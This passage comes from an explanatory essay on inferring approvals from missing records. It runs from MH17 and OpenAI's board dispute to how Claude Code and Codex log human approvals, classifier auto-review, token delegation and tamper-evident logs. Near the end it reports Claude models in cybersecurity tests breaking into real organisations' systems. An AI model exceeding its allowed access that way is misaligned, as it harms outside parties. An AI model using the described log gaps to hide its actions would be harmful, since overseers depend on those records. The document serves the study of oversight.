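| 90% | 88% | 82% | 31% |

When records are poorly kept, a missing one barely changes anyone's estimate. If *r* is 0.2, two people who start at 10% and 90% will be at 8% and 88% after learning that the file is empty. When *r* is zero, as it was for the director's call in the database case, the formula returns *p* unchanged.

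A blog post, *The Argument from Silence, Part 1*, argues more generally that a claim is probably false if it did not start out much more probable than its rival and silence is more likely under the rival, other evidence being equal. This may not hold when silence is only slightly more likely under the rival. Someone who starts at 55% and thinks the records had a 10% chance of catching a clearance (*r* = 0.1) should still put the probability of clearance at 52% after finding nothing. Silence pushes the probability below one half only if *r* exceeds 2 − 1/*p*, so a person who starts at 80% needs records that would catch more than three clearances in four.

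Under these assumptions, a missing record can never make approval more likely, so "there is no record, they must have covered it up" is a bad argument. It can become a good one if refusals also leave records. Suppose a committee records 60% of its refusals but only 20% of its approvals. Finding no record then raises the probability of approval from 50% to 67%. A missing page in a numbered register is different, because the numbering shows that the page once existed.

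The formula also leaves out false records. If someone would enter a false clearance for 10% of the actions that had none, then with *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.2, the probability that an action with no entry was cleared rises only from 44% to 47%. False records matter more when the investigator does find an entry, because it is then true only two times in three.

### Estimating how much a record would catch

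An investigator can estimate *r* by dividing it into stages. Someone has to write the clearance down, the writing has to survive, and the investigator has to find it. If the chances are 60%, 70% and 80%, then *r* is about 34%, even though each stage is more likely than not to succeed. Starting from even odds, finding no record would lower the probability of clearance only to 40%. A better search would improve the last stage, but it can't recover a decision that nobody wrote down.

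Another way to estimate *r* is to check the record against clearances known from other sources. Suppose witnesses and phone logs establish that a director cleared something on 20 occasions, and the official file mentions four of them. The best estimate of *r* is 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If clearance was as likely as not before checking the file, the file's silence lowers its probability to between 36% and 48%. That range is narrow despite the rough estimate because even an *r* of 44% is too low for silence to matter much.

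The known cases may not be typical, though. A director careless enough to leave phone logs and witnesses is probably also more careless about what goes in the file, so the test may overstate *r* for the clearances that nobody has found. An audit of routine business could be even more misleading, because an office may record 95% of its purchases and almost none of its dangerous decisions. The people who kept the record can sometimes say whether the office recorded such decisions, as the note-takers did in the Lumumba case. The Church Committee made no finding in that case on whether Eisenhower had ordered the killing.

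Investigators may also search several archives and find nothing in any of them. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that someone approved the action, and each of three archives would independently have recorded the approval half the time. Finding nothing in all three lowers the probability to 11%. But if a single instruction to keep quiet would have kept the approval out of all three, the second and third searches add no evidence, and the probability stays at 33%, as it was after the first.

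A person's silence needs different treatment from a missing record. Madsen and Yousefi, in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, suggest that a source often stays silent because an outside constraint, such as the need to be accurate, conflicts with what they want their audience to believe. In that case the silence implies that the source does not believe what they would like to say. A deputy who faces dismissal for an action would like to say that the director approved it. If the deputy testifies under oath and never says so, that is better evidence against approval than an empty log. The evidence is much weaker if the deputy hopes to keep the director's favour, since that would also be a reason to stay silent.

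### Why people disagree about *p*

People who agree on *r* can still start from very different values of *p*, often because they disagree about which cases to count. Suppose a director approved ten of a deputy's last 200 actions, which gives an estimate of 5% for *p*. Only 12 of the 200 put more than a million pounds at risk, and the director approved nine of those, which gives an estimate of 75%. With *r* at 0.5, an empty file leaves the probability of approval at under 3% using the first estimate and at 60% using the second. The second looks more relevant to an expensive action, but it rests on only 12 cases and on a threshold that someone had to choose.

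In political cases there may be no count, and *p* then depends on what people believe about a leader's character, motives and control over subordinates. The leader's opponents will tend to set it high. An investigator can't remove this disagreement but can show how much it matters by giving the result for several values of *p*, as in the table above. The investigator should also use each fact only once. If a suspicious phone call was the reason for setting *p* at 70%, it can't also count as new evidence that the superior approved.

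### MH17 and the Russian president

On 17 July 2014 a Russian Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three of the separatists' military leaders to life in prison and acquitted a fourth defendant. An international Joint Investigation Team also looked into who in Russia had supplied the launcher. Its February 2023 report found "strong indications" that President Putin had decided to supply the launcher, but not enough evidence to prosecute, according to DutchNews' *‘Strong indications’ but no case against Putin* (2023).

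The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023) describes recorded phone calls in which Russian officials said that decisions on military support rested with the president. One decision had to wait a week because "there is only one who makes a decision", and that person was at a summit in France. Putin was in France on 5 and 6 June for the D-Day commemoration. The separatists also asked for longer-range anti-aircraft systems. Officials discussed this request at the Presidential Executive Office in Moscow in the second half of June, and it then went to the defence minister and the president. The prosecutors said there was "concrete information" that the request had reached Putin and was granted. Heavier air defence systems arrived a little later, including the Buk that shot down MH17.

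The call about France is good evidence of who normally decided. But it dates from early June, before the air defence request was discussed in Moscow, so it doesn't show what Putin decided about that request. Information that he received the request and that it was granted supplies much of the missing evidence. The JIT did not know whether the request mentioned a Buk. Putin may have approved heavier air defence in general and left the choice of weapon to others, which would make his decision closer to standing authority than to approval of this launcher. A decision to supply a launcher also doesn't show that anyone in Moscow approved firing it at this aircraft. The JIT could not establish why the crew fired.

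The prosecutors' statement cites no order signed by Putin. This is almost no evidence that he didn't sign one, because any such order would be in Russia, where the investigators could not search. For them *r* was close to zero, so the case had to rest on intercepts and other positive evidence. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) argue that under certain conditions the lack of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. One of their opening examples is a person who believes a client is innocent because nobody can prove her guilty. That inference is much weaker here, since the proof may be in an archive the investigators couldn't open.

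DW reported that Russia denied any involvement. Its authorities did not answer questions about the crew, saying there had been no Russian Buk in eastern Ukraine. Russia also denies controlling the separatists, according to the University of Newcastle's *Why is the MH17 investigation shutting down*. The Dutch court rejected the first two denials and found that Russia had overall control of the DPR in July 2014. These rulings make the government's word less reliable, but they don't prove that the president approved the request. A government would probably deny his involvement whether or not he was involved, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

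The JIT was cautious about contacts whose content it did not know. The DPR's prime minister was in touch with a general of the FSB, Russia's security service, several times a day, and more than 20 times on the day of the crash. The investigators still could not establish that either man had known about the Buk in advance or had deliberately helped to shoot down the plane. Two people in touch that often during a war would have calls before almost every event.

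Criminal courts require much stronger proof than historians do. The prosecutors said that their evidence was not "complete and conclusive", and that Putin was in any case immune from prosecution as head of state. Digna van Boetzelaer, the deputy chief prosecutor, said the findings could still be important in proceedings about the liability of the Russian state. A state's responsibility doesn't depend on identifying the official who approved the weapon, and in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17.

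### OpenAI's joint safety board

The MH17 investigators had evidence of a decision but no access to the file. At OpenAI, by contrast, directors heard that an approval existed, and one of them could check.

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in October 2023 that this board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, and that GPT-4 was the first model it had reviewed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, by thezvi, gives the same account.

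Both accounts draw on an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, so their agreement confirms only what is in the excerpt. Toner has made a broader claim. According to Silicon UK, she said on a podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

If the account of the three enhancements is accurate, the argument from silence is strong here. The joint board existed to approve deployments, so its approvals should have left records, and the one Toner found suggests that they did. Suppose a director trusted Altman enough to put the chance that a given enhancement was approved at 90%, and thought the joint board recorded 95% of its approvals. Finding no record should have lowered the director's estimate of approval to 31%. The actual recording rate, *r*, is unknown, and a new committee may have kept worse records.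 If *r* were 0.5, the estimate would have fallen only to 82%.

The missing approvals don't show that Altman lied. He may have misunderstood what the joint board had agreed, repeated a colleague's mistake, or treated an informal conversation as consent. To distinguish these possibilities, an investigator would need to know who told him about the approvals and what he said when Toner raised the discrepancy.

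Thezvi's account also alleges that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the joint board. The company's head lawyer said he had given no such advice. A denial from the supposed source of a clearance is usually better evidence than a missing record, although the lawyer might have forgotten a conversation or had reasons to distance himself from it. The same account says Altman let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. If so, the release of a feature didn't show that the joint board had approved it.

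The dispute came up again in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Murati's video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth. Altman denied misleading anyone in the company and told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. This general denial did not specifically address the three enhancements.

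Altman can also point to the law firm's review that followed his brief removal in November 2023. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the published summary said the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The new board then backed him unanimously. But the summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust without explaining what caused it, and a false statement about approvals could damage trust even if the product was safe. In 2026, the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's move away from its charitable purpose, so the verdict didn't settle what the joint board had approved.

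### Command responsibility

Courts and regulators can't always wait for proof of who approved an act. In some fields the law holds a superior responsible without it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty over crimes that subordinates committed even if nobody shows that the commander ordered them. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute and judgments require three things:

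- a relationship of superior and subordinate in which the superior had effective control, meaning the real ability to prevent the crimes or punish them;
- knowledge, or reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit crimes or had done so;
- a failure to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them.

Effective control depends more on actual power than on titles. In 1998 the tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić over crimes at the Čelebići prison camp because he was in fact its commander, regardless of his formal appointment. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more prominent figure, because prosecutors had not proved that he commanded the camp and its guards.

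The tribunal's appeal judges held that a commander had "reason to know" only if information available to him would have put him on notice, such as reports of earlier abuse by the same unit. The International Criminal Court (ICC) uses a wider test for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known" in the circumstances. Under its statute, civilian superiors who did not actually know of the crimes are liable only if they consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

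Under these rules, an investigator must now look for reports of killings sent up the chain of command, which were often written down even if the order to kill prisoners never was. A missing record can also now count against the superior. If a commander claims to have punished the offenders, there should be a record of an arrest, a hearing or at least a letter to a military prosecutor. In an army that normally documents discipline, finding none of these is good evidence that the commander did nothing.

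Proof can still fail on the third requirement. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. A majority of the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they found that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a distant commander to investigate crimes in another country.

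### Senior managers in British banks

The United Kingdom applies a similar idea to banking, with much lower penalties. A parliamentary commission set up after the 2008 financial crisis and the scandals that followed found that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities and keep a map of how these fit together. Regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior posts.

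If a bank breaks a rule, a regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that area. The regulator must show that the breach occurred, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent or stop it. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016, before that requirement took effect.

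The case of Carlos Abarca shows how a regulator can apply a reasonable-steps test without proving that a manager approved any particular fault. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The move failed badly, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 under a related conduct rule because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. In particular, he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

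The regime establishes who is answerable before anything goes wrong, so investigators don't have to work it out from meeting minutes. In the database case, a similar statement might have named the platform lead as responsible for the deletion rules. An inquiry could then have asked whether one click was a reasonable safeguard for customer records, even if nobody learned of the director's call.

### Blame for other people's decisions

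Both sets of rules face the obvious objection that they blame people for what they did not decide. This objection is most serious when the penalty is severe. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. He was charged with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the atrocities or knowing of them. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting when the US Supreme Court refused to intervene in 1946, pointed out that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and control, and that the commission was now punishing him for lacking them.

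Defenders of the rules reply that superiors are answerable for their own failure to act. A commander who reads that his soldiers are killing prisoners and does nothing has made a choice, and a bank executive accepts a defined duty with the salary. Later tribunals also spelled out that a commander must have effective control of his troops to be held responsible. This answers much of Murphy's complaint, because it excludes commanders who have really lost control.

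The reply is convincing for someone who knew and did nothing. It is less convincing for a commander who only should have known, especially if the conviction is for murder or genocide rather than neglect of duty. German law separates the two cases. It punishes a commander who knowingly lets subordinates commit an international crime as if he had committed it, and treats failure to supervise them properly as a lesser offence. The objection is weaker against the Senior Managers Regime, because the usual penalties are fines and bans and the regulator must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

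Such duties also affect how much superiors want on paper. A superior is safer without a record when liability depends on proof of an order, but needs a record of the questions asked and the answers received when it depends on reasonable steps. That need should raise *r* for honest managers and make an empty file more informative. But it also gives managers a reason to collect sign-offs and assurances they never read, so a regulator still has to check whether the manager considered them.

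## What logs of automated agents record about human approval

When an AI agent acts, software writes most of the record. The developers and the company's administrators decide beforehand what each entry will contain, whereas managers who collect sign-offs choose which ones to keep. Outsiders can examine many of the choices about agent records because the makers of Claude Code and Codex, the two coding agents discussed here, publish documentation on the agents' approvals and logs.

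In this invented example, an engineer asks Claude Code, a real product, to shut down some old systems, and the agent decides to delete the "customers" database with a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Claude Code can send a log of events to a server that the company's administrators run. The table's rows on Claude Code follow Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* as it stood in October 2026.

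| Step | What is usually stored | Who stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's request | Length of the message, and its text only if someone has turned this on | Claude Code |
| Agent's plan | A change of permission mode, if the engineer approved a plan | Claude Code |
| Rule on whether to ask | "config" or "hook", if a setting or script settled the matter | Claude Code |
| Prompt on the screen | How long the agent waited for an answer, if tracing is on | Claude Code |
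| Engineer's answer | Accept or reject, and the kind of answer | Claude Code |
| Credential | The account that logged in and the permissions it received | The company's login service |
| Tool call | Name of the tool, success and duration, and the command only with detail logging | Claude Code |
| Effect | The account that connected, and perhaps the command | The database |

The last few rows are usually stored in different systems with different administrators. To connect the engineer's answer with the deletion, an investigator has to match entries across those systems by time, account or a shared identifier.

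### The engineer's answer in the log

Claude Code logs each permission decision as a "tool_decision" event. By default, the event for this deletion would contain a time, some identifiers and roughly this:

`tool: Bash | decision: accept | source: user_temporary`

Bash is the program that runs the command, and "user_temporary" here means that the engineer chose "Yes" for one command. The log includes the command itself only if someone has turned on detail logging. Otherwise, the entry is less specific than the 02:14 line in the earlier example, which named the database. The event also has an identifier that matches an entry in the session transcript, a file that Claude Code keeps separately. An investigator who obtains the transcript can use the identifier to find out what the engineer accepted, although Anthropic warns that the transcript's format changes between versions.

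The "source" field has six possible values. The broadest is "config", which means that Claude Code allowed or blocked the action without prompting anyone. It could have done so because of a rule in the engineer's own settings, a company-wide policy, the current permission mode, or a grant that the engineer gave earlier in the session. The event doesn't record which of these applied. A rule written by the platform lead would look the same as one written by the engineer, so an investigator would need the settings as they stood that night.

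The same value can also mean different things in different kinds of session. In an ordinary terminal session, "user_temporary" appears only when the user answers, and later actions under the same grant appear as "config". In sessions run through the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building the agent into other programs, those later actions also appear as "user_temporary", so ten such entries could be ten answers, or one answer and nine automatic matches.

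Software updates can also change what a log entry means. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some technical failures of the permission prompt as "user_reject", so older logs can show a refusal when no person refused.

With detail logging on, the event includes the full command and a description of it, but none of the listed fields stores the prompt as the engineer saw it. A separate tracing feature, off by default, measures how long the agent waited for a permission decision. Those waiting times would allow the kind of analysis that reporters did of Cigna's denials.

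The input that someone approved may also differ from the input that ran. A company can attach a hook, a script that runs at a set point in the agent's work, and a permission decision can rewrite the command before the tool runs. Anthropic notes that the decision event and the result event may then contain different details. An investigator who reads only one of them could attribute the wrong command to the engineer.

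The user fields can also fail to identify a person. In channel sessions of Claude Tag, which people use by tagging Claude in a shared channel, the agent uses an identity shared by the whole organisation. Anthropic tells administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who tagged Claude.

All of this depends on the export being turned on and working. Unless administrators have locked the relevant settings, a developer or a settings file in a code repository can turn parts of it off, so a project that an engineer downloads could stop the event log. If a script supplies the login details for the company's log server and the script fails, the server receives nothing from that session until the script works again.

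Anthropic's agent product Cowork has its own monitoring settings and a similar event stream. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, administrators can see whether the user approved or rejected an action, or the agent began it automatically under existing permissions.

### Approval without a prompt

So far the engineer has answered a prompt, but Claude Code no longer works that way by default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start most interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Each action goes through a fixed order of checks:

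1. Rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt usually settle the matter at once.
2. Claude Code approves most read-only actions, and most edits to files in the working folder.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

By default, the classifier would block the agent from deleting a database that the agent did not create in that session and the user did not name. The engineer's request to "shut down some old systems" would probably not be enough to allow it. If the engineer then typed "delete the customers database", the classifier could treat the message as approval and let the command run. The human approval would then be that message, and the default log would record only its length.

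A user who approves a forced push (which overwrites the history of shared code) in conversation has to name the branch. Saying only "You can force-push" does not clear the block. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user grants it as a standing permission. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier searches the transcript for these limits at each check, but a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

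Anthropic's *Auto mode config* describes how an organisation can also list the code repositories, storage buckets and internet domains it trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine work with them. The list is a standing authorisation, and the person who wrote it may have left the company by the time an agent relies on it.

A single keystroke can approve more than it seems to. A prompt for one shell command may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which accepts the command and also hands later decisions in the session to the classifier. In plan mode, where the agent proposes changes before making them, approving the plan can have the same effect. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but it approves a plan that is awaiting an answer. The log has an event for a mode change, with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, but it has no field for the plan.

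The classifier also checks work that an agent delegates to a sub-agent, and none of these checks requires a person to respond. It checks the task before the sub-agent starts, then each action that needs review, and then the finished work. If it flags the finished work, the main agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a warning attached.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026 version) describes two controls on Codex, a sandbox that limits what the agent can technically reach and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. In the standard setting, Codex can edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, so it would normally have to ask before deleting a database on another server.

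The user answers these requests by default, but a setting called "auto_review" sends eligible ones to a separate agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this reviewer replaces manual approval at the edge of the sandbox. According to OpenAI, it considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. It can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy permits them, and must refuse critical-risk ones. It can allow a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

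The Codex app can show the risk level that the reviewer model gave a request and its assessment of how far the user authorised the action. This assessment is unusual in an approval record because it is a model's judgment about what a person consented to. If the model misread the conversation, the record would describe an approval that the user never meant to give.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a triage agent that helps security staff investigate alerts. It reads the original request, tool activity, approval decisions and results from Codex logs, then passes its analysis to the security team. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), describes a Codex event that records whether an approval came from configuration or from a user. The event covers only commands that went through Codex on machines where the export was working, so it cannot prove,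 as Vaughan argues, that no shell command ran in production without either a matching rule or "an explicit human click".

### Whose name the credential carries

Before the database deletes anything, it checks a credential, often a token, which is a piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password. If the agent uses the engineer's own token, the database logs the engineer as the person who deleted the records, even if the engineer didn't type the command or know about it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log an action by the user.

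Token exchange offers a way to keep the two apart. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set out the method in 2020 in a standard called RFC 8693. Suppose the engineer's clean-up agent starts a second agent to do the deleting:

1. The engineer logs in, and the clean-up agent receives a token for the engineer.
2. The clean-up agent sends this token to the login server with proof of its own identity, and gets back a token that names both of them.
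3. The deletion agent does the same with that second token.

The contents of the final token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "engineer",
  "aud": "customers-database",
  "scope": "database.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deletion-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "clean-up-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agents are using. "aud" (audience) is the service that should accept the token, and "scope" is what the token permits. The outer "act" (actor) names the party now acting for the engineer, and the inner one names the party that acted before it. A longer chain would have more levels, with the earliest actor innermost.

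Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider the token's top-level fields and the current actor, but not the earlier actors in the inner entries, who are listed for information only. The database could therefore refuse this token because the deletion agent isn't allowed to delete, but not because the clean-up agent appears in an inner entry. An investigator can still use that entry as a history of how the authority reached the deletion agent.

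That history includes only the agents that exchanged a token. If the clean-up agent passed its own token to the deletion agent, the deletion agent would not appear. The login server can also issue a token with no "act" field. The standard calls this impersonation, because the service then can't distinguish the agent from the person.

Even a complete chain is weak evidence that the engineer approved a particular deletion. It shows that the login server accepted the delegation for a type of action, usually for a limited time. Within that time, the agent could use the same token to delete one database or ten, and the engineer might have logged in hours earlier for another purpose.

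The names can also be lost before a request reaches the target. South describes gateways that accept a detailed agent token and exchange it for a plain API key (a fixed code that identifies a program), because an older system behind the gateway can't read the token. The gateway's log can then include the names of the engineer and the agent, while the older system's log has only the key. An investigator who starts from the damaged database needs to know about the gateway to find the names.

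Tracing can help connect the logs. When it is on, Claude Code passes a trace identifier to the shell commands it runs. A program that reads the identifier can include it in its own records, and a shared identifier is better evidence of a match than similar timestamps.

### Approvals tied to one exact action

Some agents work for hours after the user has left, so a prompt on the screen may go unanswered. For such cases, South recommends a standard called CIBA, which sends the approval request to the person's phone and lets the agent carry on with other work until the answer arrives. The request can include a message describing the planned action. But if the agent writes that message, the person is approving a description that may not match the command the agent later runs.

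A stronger design has the person sign the action itself. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and which changes completely if the data changes at all. The company's software would first write the action in a fixed form, *a*, such as "delete, database customers, server 4". It would add a one-time number, *n*, and an expiry time, *t*, and compute

*d* = H(*a* ‖ *n* ‖ *t*),

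where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The engineer's phone would show the action and sign *d* with a secret key that never leaves the phone. Before deleting anything, the database would compute *d* again from the command it had actually received and check the signature against it.

If the engineer signed for "customers-test" and the agent sent "customers", the two hashes would differ and the database would reject the command. The one-time number prevents the agent from using the same approval twice, provided the database records used numbers. An auditor could repeat the check years later if the command, number, expiry time and signature had all been kept. The signature would prove that someone used the engineer's key for this exact deletion, but not that the engineer read the screen.

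European payment law already requires a similar link. When a customer approves an online payment, the bank has to generate an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid. This method suits payments because the amount and the payee are most of what matters. A 300-line code change, or a shell command that runs another script, is harder to put into a form that a person can judge on a phone.

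Claude Code has a weaker version of the same protection for its automatic reviews. If a hook changes an action after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can block the changed version, according to Anthropic. This ties the verdict to the reviewed text, but the verdict comes from a model and is not signed by a person.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A signed approval is no use if someone can delete it from the log. Claude Code's transcripts are ordinary files on the machine where the agent runs. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from writing to them by default, which gives them some protection from the agent but none from a person with access to the machine.

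Companies can copy log events to storage that prevents changes. Vaughan suggests an Amazon service with a feature called Object Lock, and calls the result a tamper-proof record of every autonomous action. But the lock doesn't protect events that never leave the engineer's laptop, or that someone alters before they reach the storage.

A hash chain allows anyone with the log to check it for later changes. Each entry *e* has a hash that also covers the hash before it:

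*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

If someone edits entry 500 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, the hashes of that entry and the 500 after it no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all 501 hashes in well under a second, so the chain reveals such an edit only if somebody else holds a recent hash to compare it with.

Suppose the company sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour on the hour. At 02:40 an administrator could still remove the 02:14 deletion from the log, rebuild the chain and send a valid hash at 03:00. If the administrator made the same change after 03:00, the auditor would detect it. Sending hashes more often shortens the period in which someone can rewrite the log unnoticed, but it doesn't help detect entries that were never written.

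Checking a long chain means reading every entry. Many public logs avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it. The operator can then show that an entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Outsiders can also compare the top hashes they were given to check that the operator showed them all the same log.

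### The IETF draft on auditing agents

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, September 2026) proposes a way to combine several of these techniques. Kühlewind works for Ericsson and Birkholz for Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, which means they submitted it themselves and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. This second version expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

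In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company has its own logs, and the user can't tell which agent went wrong.

The draft's answer has three layers. In the first, everyone involved keeps their own records, so the airline logs the request it received instead of relying on the agent's account. The second is a shared context sent with each request, which includes an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, and the names of the party acting and the party it acts for. The third, which is optional, adds outside evidence about the records. The table applies the draft's four types of record to the flight, with invented details.

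| Type of record | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Who passed what authority to whom, and its limits | The user's agent lets the agency's agent buy one economy ticket |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what someone is permitted to do | The user approves a higher price |
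| Action | What happened at the service | The airline issues a business-class ticket |

If all four records existed and shared an identifier, the user could see that the error came after the first delegation. The user could also work out what each agent was permitted to do at any moment by reading the authorisation transitions in sequence.

The draft's sample records are illustrations with placeholder field names, but they show what an auditor could check. In one, an agent with permission to write to a calendar creates an entry at 10:00. In another with the same task identifier, a user approval at 10:02 widens the permission from reading the calendar to writing to it. If both came from one real task, the auditor would have to ask how the agent already had write permission at 10:00. In a third sample, the agent passes on permission to send email, which is not among its permissions in the other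 samples. An auditor could not spot either discrepancy in an ordinary log that recorded only "calendar entry created".

The third layer combines attestation with a transparency log. Attestation is evidence of where a record came from, such as a signature or a check on the software and settings of the machine that produced it. An operator can add entries to a transparency log but can't quietly remove them. The log issues a receipt for each record, so no one can later deny that the record existed in that form. Neither shows that a record is true, since a correctly configured machine can record a false claim and a transparency log can preserve it.

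Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and argue that its record of its own actions can't be proof enough for an outsider. They prefer that an independent service collect and sign the records. Their draft also allows each agent's operator to run its own store and exchange records with other operators, though they accept that this requires more trust in that operator. They list problems their design doesn't solve, including a service that refuses to record what happened and collusion among all the operators.

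Better records also create a privacy problem. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, and a shared identifier lets outsiders connect a user's activity across many services. The draft suggests registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere. It also suggests that a company could replace the list of earlier actors with an opaque code before a request leaves its systems. An investigator at the receiving company would then need the first company's help to find out who started the task.

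### The EU AI Act's logging rules

No law yet sets requirements for agents in general that are as detailed as the draft's. The EU AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, and some AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A coding agent that cleans up a company's databases would not normally count as high-risk.

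The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

Article 12 requires automatic logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor it in use. For most systems, it does not require the logs to record who approved an action.

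Article 12(3) has a narrow exception for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14(5), under which nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Where the rule applies, an investigator should be able to find two names for each match that led to action. The list doesn't include what the two people looked at or how long they took.

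Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't require it to log each decision they make. Six months may be enough to investigate a deletion that someone notices the next morning. But if the platform lead wrote the rule behind the deletion a year earlier, and only a log entry from that day recorded it, six months could be too short to trace the rule to them.

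## Whether agent logs have the same gaps

Agent logs can have the same gaps as the human records, though some of those gaps are much easier to close. Longer retention would preserve more of an agent log, but it can't add a decision that nobody recorded.

### Where agent logs are better

An agent can act only through software, and its operator can make that software record every step. People can pass on an order in a corridor and leave no trace, but an instruction from one agent to another has to travel through a computer system, and whoever runs that system can keep a copy. The record of the lower part of the approval chain, from the first instruction to the final action, can therefore be far more complete than anything investigators had for Srebrenica or the Congo.

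The Hugging Face attack supports this. OpenAI's technical report on it gives the time, to the minute, of dozens of agent actions between 20 April and 19 July 2026. Companies can also search far more of these records than any inquiry into human conversations could. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases of Claude models breaking into the systems of real organisations, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for possible internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

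But a complete log can go unread for months. In August Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

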